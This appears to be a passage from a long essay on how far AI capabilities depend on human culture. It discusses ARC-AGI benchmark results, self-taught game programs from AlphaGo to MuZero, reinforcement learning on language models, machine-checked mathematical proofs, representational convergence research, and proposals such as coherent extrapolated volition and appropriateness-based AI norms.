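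The format requires some learning too. A test-taker has to see the left-hand grid as the earlier one, treat the colours as symbols, and accept that a stranger has hidden exactly one intended rule in the examples. The Kpelle farmers might well have found a different rule and defended it. The developers set the difficulty of the second version with about 400 people in San Diego, so their trials don't test for cultural differences.

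Case and Danger also provide some evidence of what a program can do with a few built-in ideas. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in each puzzle, guided by pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It has no neural network and learns nothing from human text. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved nearly twice that share of the hidden puzzles, but at over 5,000 times the cost per puzzle. However, AlexNot's core knowledge still came from people, because two people wrote the pattern-matchers.

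### The scores in late 2026

ARC-AGI has had three versions, and AI systems have now largely mastered all of them. *ARC-AGI In 2026* (Adaline Labs, 2026) describes the first as looking "solved" at the top end. On the second, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, according to the organizers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, put the best commercial model at 37.6 per cent and a system built around another model at 54 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25 per cent, and four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize.

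The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. Players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both scored below 1 per cent. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent. By December the best results looked like this:

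| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The set-up, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. With the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

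Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, but this can't be the whole explanation. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that similar settings tripled GPT-5.6's low score, which still left it far below Astra's. The model and the harness both matter, and because their effects multiply, there is no obvious way to say how much of the result belongs to each. Similarly, people do better at long games when they are allowed to take notes, but neither condition gives a truer measure of their intelligence.

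The rise from below 1 per cent to 81 per cent in nine months also raises the questions psychologists asked about the Dutch conscripts. The models may have become better either at reasoning in general or at this kind of test. Each puzzle on the hidden test is new, but the style is familiar. The four largest American laboratories were already reporting their models' ARC scores in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* argued that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how much they knew about a subject. That claim is harder to defend after a year in which AI systems also proved major open theorems, so practice is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

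A puzzle may require only core knowledge, but its solver can use much more. Astra turned the games into logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. Language models learn both logic and notation from human writing. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that learned each new game entirely from its own trials and notes, but it too started from a large language model. The main exception in the 2026 results is a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that its developers trained from scratch. It scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for the second version, though it presumably learned from puzzles that people had designed.

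## Machines that learn without human knowledge

Nearly all of the best systems on ARC-AGI began by learning from human writing, but some older programs did not learn from people in this way. In 2017 a program became the strongest Go player in the world without training on any games between people. Programs like this are the best technical evidence for the linear-progress narrative, because they seem to replace everything a culture had learned about a subject with their own experience.

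### The Bitter Lesson

The usual argument for expecting more machines of this kind comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of some reward. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, he saw that researchers had repeatedly built their knowledge of a subject into programs, which helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Eventually more general methods overtook these programs by using much more computing power, which kept getting cheaper. Sutton thinks two methods can go on using more power almost without limit: learning and search, which means looking through many possibilities.

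The chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, several entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Sutton wants machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

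In this version of the obstruction claim, human knowledge helps a program at first and later holds it back, much as the English steelworkers' tradition did with their American employers. But Sutton's evidence concerns knowledge that researchers write into a program by hand. The speech recognizers that won had learned from recordings of people talking, and language is part of culture. Sutton could be right about programming even if machines got nearly all their knowledge from culture, as long as they learned it themselves.

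Some built-in knowledge remained even in his own examples. He notes that modern image-recognition networks still use convolution, which rests on the assumption that a pattern should be detected the same way wherever it appears in a picture.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind removed human input from its game-playing programs in stages. It began with Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences, far too many to search.

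Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the first program, AlphaGo, in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games between people until it could predict an expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and beat the original in over 80 per cent of games. They trained another network to estimate who was winning. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

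AlphaGo played better when the original network, which imitated people, suggested moves for its search than when the stronger network did. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single move.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and repeated the following steps.

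1. A neural network looks at the position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. At first its answers are worthless.
2. The program explores 1,600 continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that look promising. The move it settles on is usually much better than the network's first guess.
3. It plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
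4. The network adjusts to predict both the moves that the search chose and the winner. This makes the next round of searches better.

Learning can start from random play because every game has a winner, and even a random game's result contains a little information about which positions are good. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so it is never too strong or too weak to learn from.

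After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games. The second match is the most relevant to the obstruction claim, because it suggests that starting from human games held a program back even when it later trained by playing itself. It isn't a clean test, though, because Master also kept some features that people had designed by hand.

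Another comparison shows that playing well is different from playing like a person. The team trained a network of the same design only to predict expert moves. This network remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what professionals would do, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017) concluded in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

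AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of 100-game matches, with a separate copy of AlphaZero trained for each game. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It won 90 games and lost 8 against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million and judged them using rules that people had refined over decades.

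Some chess players complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match a year later, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 (Pete, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero still used the rules of each game to work out what would happen after a move. Its successor, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences instead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only what mattered for choosing a move: which moves were good, who would win, and any points scored. MuZero could represent the position in any way that helped, even if nobody could reconstruct the board from it. It matched AlphaZero at Go,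 chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

| Program | Human input removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Much of the hand-written advice in earlier programs | Millions of expert moves, some hand-designed features, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert moves and hand-designed features | The rules, a scoring method, the board's shape and symmetries |
| AlphaZero | The symmetries and most tuning for a particular game | The rules, the board's shape, the typical number of legal moves |
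| MuZero | The rules, when looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, the score, a system to run the games |

People also designed the learning methods, chose the games and decided that the programs should try to win.

### What the games show

AlphaGo Zero's strategy is among the best available examples of expert knowledge that is culture-free in origin, and it is some of the best evidence for the direction claim. Bell and Gray may both have invented the telephone because they knew the same equipment, but AlphaGo Zero could not have learned its openings from other players. It still rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play. Similarly, AlphaZero found and often played each of the twelve most popular human chess openings.

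The programs did not follow the human path exactly. Beginners at Go learn early about the "ladder", a long diagonal chase across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to play it only late in training. It also came to favor some corner sequences that no professional had known. Similarly, people on separate continents reached many of the same results in writing and metalworking, but in a different order. A game's goal and rules are fixed in advance, though, so we would expect independent Go players to agree much more than independent civilizations do.

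AlphaGo Zero worked without any Go tradition, but it still needed a scoring convention because the game's usual rules leave some matters to custom. Human players stop when they agree that nothing important remains to be decided, and the usual Chinese, Japanese and Korean methods give no definite score if a game ends before the boundaries are settled. A program that starts by playing at random has not yet learned when to stop. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a precise version of the rules named after its two creators, and used Chinese rules for its matches.

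The simulator was probably the most important thing people supplied. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and run millions of games for very little money. A learner that needed 4.9 million real-world experiments, at one a day, would take more than 13,000 years. It could run many at once, and a better learner might need far fewer, but a clinical trial will always cost more than a simulated game of Go.

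### Experience in place of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want to extend this kind of learning from games to the world. They argue that AI has almost used up the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They conclude that future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, including the results of their actions, without a person judging each action in advance. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

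Silver and Sutton also worry that a machine trained on human thought inherits human errors. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and one from 50 years ago by quantum mechanics. They argue that moving past each way of thinking required experiments. This is a good reason to let machines do experiments, but a weaker reason to train them without human knowledge. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, physicists still use quantum mechanics, and the people who went beyond Newton had studied his work.

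The proposed rewards also depend heavily on culture. Silver and Sutton's list of signals from the world includes physical quantities such as energy consumption, but also profit, income, exam results and "likes". In one example, an agent helps a user learn Spanish and is rewarded according to the user's exam results. The agent would need no examples from Spanish teachers, but Spanish and exams are both human institutions. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data are not opposites, giving the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience that includes interacting with people.

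Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more through its own practice, so people supplied about 0.1 per cent of the total. Culture's contribution can be essential even when it is this small. The human proofs helped AlphaProof to get started, because a machine that types symbols at random will almost never produce an interesting proof to learn from. Go is different in this respect, since even two random players will produce a winner. People also wrote the problems from which AlphaProof's practice material came, and translated the Olympiad questions into formal language.

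Two companies are now trying to go further. One is Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. The company plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without first training on human data. Such a machine would be very nearly culture-free in origin. The company still had no product in June, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

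Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they want agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us". They think the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that an agent will always need to update its picture of it. If they are right, the method that worked for Go will not carry over easily, because nobody can build the simulator it would need.

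### Models trained on human writing

Meanwhile, most of the progress in general-purpose AI has come from language models, which begin by learning to predict human text. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare these models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, usually in a condensed form. For example, a buyer can learn something about the supply of tin from its price, without visiting any mines. On this view, someone who asks a language model a question is drawing on what millions of people wrote, more than consulting a separate mind.

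Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, take a similar view and give evidence of how much culture such methods can capture. Researchers have used patterns in a scientific field's publications to predict which discoveries separate teams will make at nearly the same time. This also supports Merton's explanation of multiple discovery, since the teams work from the same store of ideas.

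The comparison with printing is right about where a model's abilities come from, but it can understate what the model does with them. A model can prove theorems, which a printing press can't. People also get most of their knowledge from culture, and some of them discover things that nobody knew. So a model that learned from human writing isn't culture-free in origin, but it may still be able to do more than rearrange what people wrote.

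R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, combines the two kinds of learning. DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from trillions of words and word fragments, most of them written by people. It then gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without worked solutions. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's summary of the method, "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

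R1-Zero's share of correct answers in a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its own steps, although nobody had shown it how during this stage of training.

The earlier training on human text made this possible. If a model gets a problem right 15.6 per cent of the time and makes sixteen attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 93 per cent, so it nearly always has something to learn from. If it got the problem right one time in a million, the chance would be about one in 60,000. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained in this way solved more problems than the original models when each had one try at a problem, but fewer when each had hundreds. In those experiments, reinforcement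 learning mostly made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. That conclusion is harder to extend to the models of 2026, which have solved problems that nobody had managed to solve.

R1-Zero also broke the human convention of staying in one language, and mixing languages made its reasoning hard to read. For the next version, DeepSeek added some readable examples and a reward for staying in one language, and found that this reward slightly reduced the model's performance. Ayres might have seen this as a custom holding back a technique, though people who need to check the reasoning have a practical reason to want it readable.

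### Collins on socialization

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued for decades that machines cannot fully master human language and expertise without becoming part of human society. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that no team succeeded using only published instructions. The successful teams had been in contact with people who had already built one, and they learned some things that nobody had managed to write down.

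In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins applied this idea to AI. Social groups keep changing what counts as a correct use of a word or a sensible response, so he thought a machine would have to take part in social life to keep up. In one of his examples, a writer deliberately misspells "weird" to prove a point. A good editor leaves the mistake alone, while a spell-checker corrects it.

Current language models handle that sentence easily. They also hold long conversations, recognize irony and adjust their tone to the reader, all without anything like a human childhood. If Collins means that a machine must live among people to become fluent, the models are strong evidence against his claim.

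But the models learned from an enormous record of people talking to each other, and developers then trained them further on people's judgements of their answers. This could count as indirect socialization. Collins's idea that fluency comes from a community, not from general reasoning, has held up quite well. Nobody has produced a fluent speaker of English by self-play. Two machines that started from nothing might develop a code to communicate, but nothing in that process would lead them to English.

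His laser study also suggests that models trained on text might still have difficulty, because they can't learn what no document contains, such as how a particular instrument feels when it is about to jam. A machine with cameras and hands might learn this by trying, much as the first person to build the laser did. In that case, the models would be limited more by a lack of practice than by a lack of social contact.

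### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that knowledge always depends on culture. In the proof-checking language Lean, an author writes out a theorem and its proof in complete detail, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or who runs the program.

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process of reading it, explaining it to colleagues and using it in other work. They thought formal proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read, and so could never earn the same trust. Proof checkers have largely overcome this objection. People still have to trust the checker, but they don't have to read every proof it accepts, and the checker is a single program that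 thousands of users can examine.

Machines now produce proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a computer could check. A mathematician who took a week to check each of the other 400 or so would need almost eight years.

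Some results are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that move every point of a space using polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y*. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial rule can move every point back. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that end up in the same place, since no rule could then send both back.

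In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to have been found by brute force. Even in three dimensions, with only terms of degree at most four and coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, there are 3<sup>105</sup> possible polynomial maps to search, or about 10<sup>50</sup>.

These results are culture-free in content if anything is. A critic who says that every result is valid only within a culture has to explain what a different culture would get by multiplying out the same polynomials. That culture could ignore the results, or prefer a logic in which some of the proofs don't count, but the two points would still coincide.

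### What a checker leaves open

The new proofs are not culture-free in origin. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and the other committee members said that the earlier human work the proof relies on had not received proper credit.

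A missing citation makes it harder to tell how much the machine did alone. A result looks more independent of culture when readers can't see which ideas came from earlier work. Lean doesn't check for missing citations, because a proof is equally valid whether its main idea is new or came from an old paper.

A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, subtracting 1 from 0 gives 0. Someone might want to say that no number equals itself minus one, and write this as a statement about natural numbers. Lean would then accept a proof that the statement is false, with 0 as the counterexample. Mathematicians would notice such a simple mistake, but a statement about quantum fields depends on a long series of definitions, and a person has to judge whether these describe what physicists mean by a theory. A machine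 could help by testing the definitions on familiar cases, but a person would still have to decide which cases the definitions must get right.

A valid proof also doesn't make a theorem worth proving. Lean will accept a proof that 4,817 + 2,945 = 7,762 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. OpenAI's model worked on problems it was given, and the Jacobian conjecture was famous because mathematicians had cared about it for decades. One could program a machine to choose its own problems, for example by looking for theorems that would shorten many other proofs. This might work very well, and would probably pick out some problems that people consider important. But its ranking of problems would depend on which other proofs counted and how heavily, much as a universal intelligence score depends on the choice of reference machine.

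The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs are only one part of this. In the 1970s he had proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years people began to leave the subject and advise others not to enter it, because they thought he was solving everything. Thurston believed that plenty of interesting work remained, but he had given his colleagues theorems faster than the ways of thinking that led to them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and a lively community grew up around the subject.

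A machine that produces hundreds of papers at once could have the same effect on many fields. It could also explain its proofs, and may be a patient teacher. But a proof can be correct before anyone understands it. Tao, for example, called his article a "digestion" of a counterexample that people could already verify.

How much this matters depends on what people want from mathematics. An engineer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works, just as Hadza men can hunt with bows they only partly understand. Thurston's argument is therefore a weak objection for someone who cares only about technical capability. It is a stronger objection to treating the number of proved theorems as a complete measure of progress in mathematics, because that number could keep growing even after everyone had stopped reading the theorems.

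## Would more capable minds agree on facts and values?

Rational convergence is the assumption that reasoners under ideal conditions would end up with the same beliefs or values. If it holds for everything, then whenever two cultures contradict each other, at least one of them has made a mistake that a superintelligence could correct. Conventions would survive, since driving on the left isn't a mistake, but almost no other differences would. The assumption could also hold for facts and fail for values. Two mathematicians who accept the same proof, for example, can still disagree about whether the theorem was worth proving, though some people expect better reasoning to remove even that sort of disagreement.

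### Do AI models grow alike?

AI models offer an unusual way to study convergence because researchers can examine how they represent the world. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Under the hypothesis, pictures and text are like those shadows, and models trained on either will recover the same underlying reality.

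Nobody can compare the lists directly, because the third number in one model's list has nothing to do with the third number in another's. Huh and colleagues instead compared which things each model puts close together. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have three of their ten neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. The two models' score is the average over all the items. A perfect match scores 1, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

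Language models that predicted text better also tended to score higher on similarity to vision models, although they had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

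They suggest three reasons for the trend. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also show mathematically that convergence would happen in a simplified world. Suppose a model learns to tell which observations occur close together in time. The best such model makes the similarity of two observations, *a* and *b*, equal to

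log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

plus a constant. *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together, and *P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If clouds and umbrellas each appear in 10 per cent of scenes, and both appear in 5 per cent, the ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6.

Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. The pictures then occur together in the same pattern as the events, as do the sentences, so a model trained on either learns the same similarities. The real world doesn't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech", one of Huh and colleagues' examples.

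### How much likeness survives testing

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from scientific models. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a string of letters describing a molecule as input, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. On structures very different from their training data, however, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Similar representations alone therefore don't show that models have learned something.

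Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, because larger models can look more alike by chance. Longer lists of numbers inflate some measures of similarity, and extra layers give researchers more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which things are close together, but not on how close they are.

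You, Jang and colleagues found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that this agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. They worked out the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model, then compared the networks. More capable models' networks increasingly linked the same pairs of items, but there was much less convergence when the lengths of the links also had to match. Similarly, two sketch maps can show the same roads between towns with different errors in the distances.

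*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is mostly an effect of small samples. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may both match a car with the only other car in the collection. With millions, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't be the whole explanation.

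Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The original trend would predict that language models that do better on reasoning tests match vision models more closely, but Koepke and colleagues also found that this no longer holds for recent models.

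None of these experiments directly measures agreement about facts. German and Swiss surveyors use different numbers for the height of the Laufenburg bridge, but they can still agree completely about the bridge. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) similarly reports that small image-recognition networks with different training histories reached average accuracies of 98.73 and 98.69 per cent, while their representations remained measurably different. So the lack of a single representation is only weak evidence that capable minds would disagree about the world.

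### A shared world or shared reading

Similarity between models is also weaker evidence of a shared grasp of reality than it seems. If every book and website called whales fish, two models trained on them would both put whales near cod because they had learned the same mistake. The same problem arose with Bell and Gray's telephones. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, so those biases would remain.

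Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of shared data directly. They trained pairs of small models on datasets ranging from entirely separate to identical. The more data two models shared, the more alike they generally became. In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but learned to label different features, such as the shape or the digit. The more the labels overlapped, the more alike the models' representations became. The link was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped, as they do for the large commercial models, which learn from much of the same internet to do much the same jobs.

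Some of the likeness between language models must also come from the standard design that most of them share, which engineers copy from one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models, whose settings are random, were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

A shared world could still explain some of the rest. Pictures and text overlap less directly than two collections of text do, yet models trained on pictures still agree with models trained on text about broad categories. But people photograph what interests them and write captions in the words of their culture, so this test isn't free of culture either. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) favours the shared world in its title, but says that separating its effect from that of shared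 training data "remains an open question".

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical difficulty. Suppose a pattern of activity in a model appears for horses, and also for cows at dusk. The pattern might represent horses and be wrong about the cows, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at dusk". Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't settle which interpretation is right. One would have to see how the models use it, for instance whether they correct themselves when the light improves.

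The better evidence that reasoners converge on facts comes from cases where something outside them corrects their beliefs, like the B-meson measurements in California and Japan. It is harder to say what would correct their values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He didn't want programmers to write down a list of values, because a list would preserve the errors of its time. A list from ancient Athens, for example, would have allowed slavery. Instead, the AI would predict what people would want under better conditions, roughly as follows:

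1. It starts with what a person wants and why. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who wants a diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would follow the person's instruction and defeat the purpose of it.
2. It works out what the person would want if they knew more and could think faster.
3. It allows for the changes people would like to make in themselves. Someone who wishes they were less spiteful gets counted without some of the spite.
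4. It imagines these people continuing to develop together, since people's views depend partly on whom they live with and talk to.
5. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky used "spread" for uncertainty about what a person would want, "muddle" for conflict among the person's own wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
6. It compares everybody's predicted wishes and acts where they cohere.

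Many disagreements could disappear at the second step. The villagers of Los Molinas wanted to be healthy, so if they had known about microbes, they would probably have wanted to boil their water. But a disagreement about how to honour the dead may not depend on any false belief, in which case more knowledge would not necessarily end it.

The last step deals with cases where predicted wishes conflict. The AI is not supposed to choose one side or compromise between them. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorize one. He suggested that a strong, clear objection from 10 per cent of humanity might override a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. If few wishes cohered, the AI would have little to do. So the proposal doesn't require people to agree about everything, but it would be of little use if they agreed about nothing important.

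The fourth step is the hardest to specify, because the same people might come to agree on different things if they grew up together in different imagined histories. Yudkowsky answered that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. But the AI needs a method to predict which method people would want, so somebody still has to choose the first one. The result may depend on that choice, as with the reference machine in the formula for universal intelligence.

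### Sewing a quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress* that much work on AI safety rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would reach a single correct answer. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, though they were not writing on the company's behalf. They want AI researchers to stop relying on this axiom, which they compare to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom and get a different but consistent geometry, such as the geometry of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues think AI researchers can similarly drop convergence and still have a workable approach to safety.

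Their alternative takes its central image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep". On this view, societies hold together through courts, parliaments, customs and habits of compromise rather than through shared deepest values. Members of a parliament can disagree about almost everything and still pass laws if they follow its rules.

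Leibo and colleagues also use the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick and thin morality. Thick morality is the detailed moral life of a particular community, with its own ideas of honour, duty or piety. Thin morality consists of general principles, such as preventing harm, that people in many communities could accept. They doubt that members of a community can reliably tell which of their own rules are thin, because a person who breaks a pointless rule may get the same angry looks as one who breaks an essential rule. They conclude that attempts to give AI a neutral, thin morality will include parts of some community's thick morality.

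They therefore want AI to aim at appropriateness, meaning behaviour that fits the norms of a particular setting. A comedy-writing assistant might reasonably offer a rude joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Their appropriateness framework has four design principles:

- contextual grounding, so that the system knows where it is, whom it is dealing with and which customs apply;
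- community customization, so that groups can shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society;
- continual adaptation, so that the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change; and
- polycentric governance, which divides decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators so that no single body controls them all.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to the first principle. A system can behave more tactfully if it has details of someone's family, religion and location, but it then holds a lot of private information.

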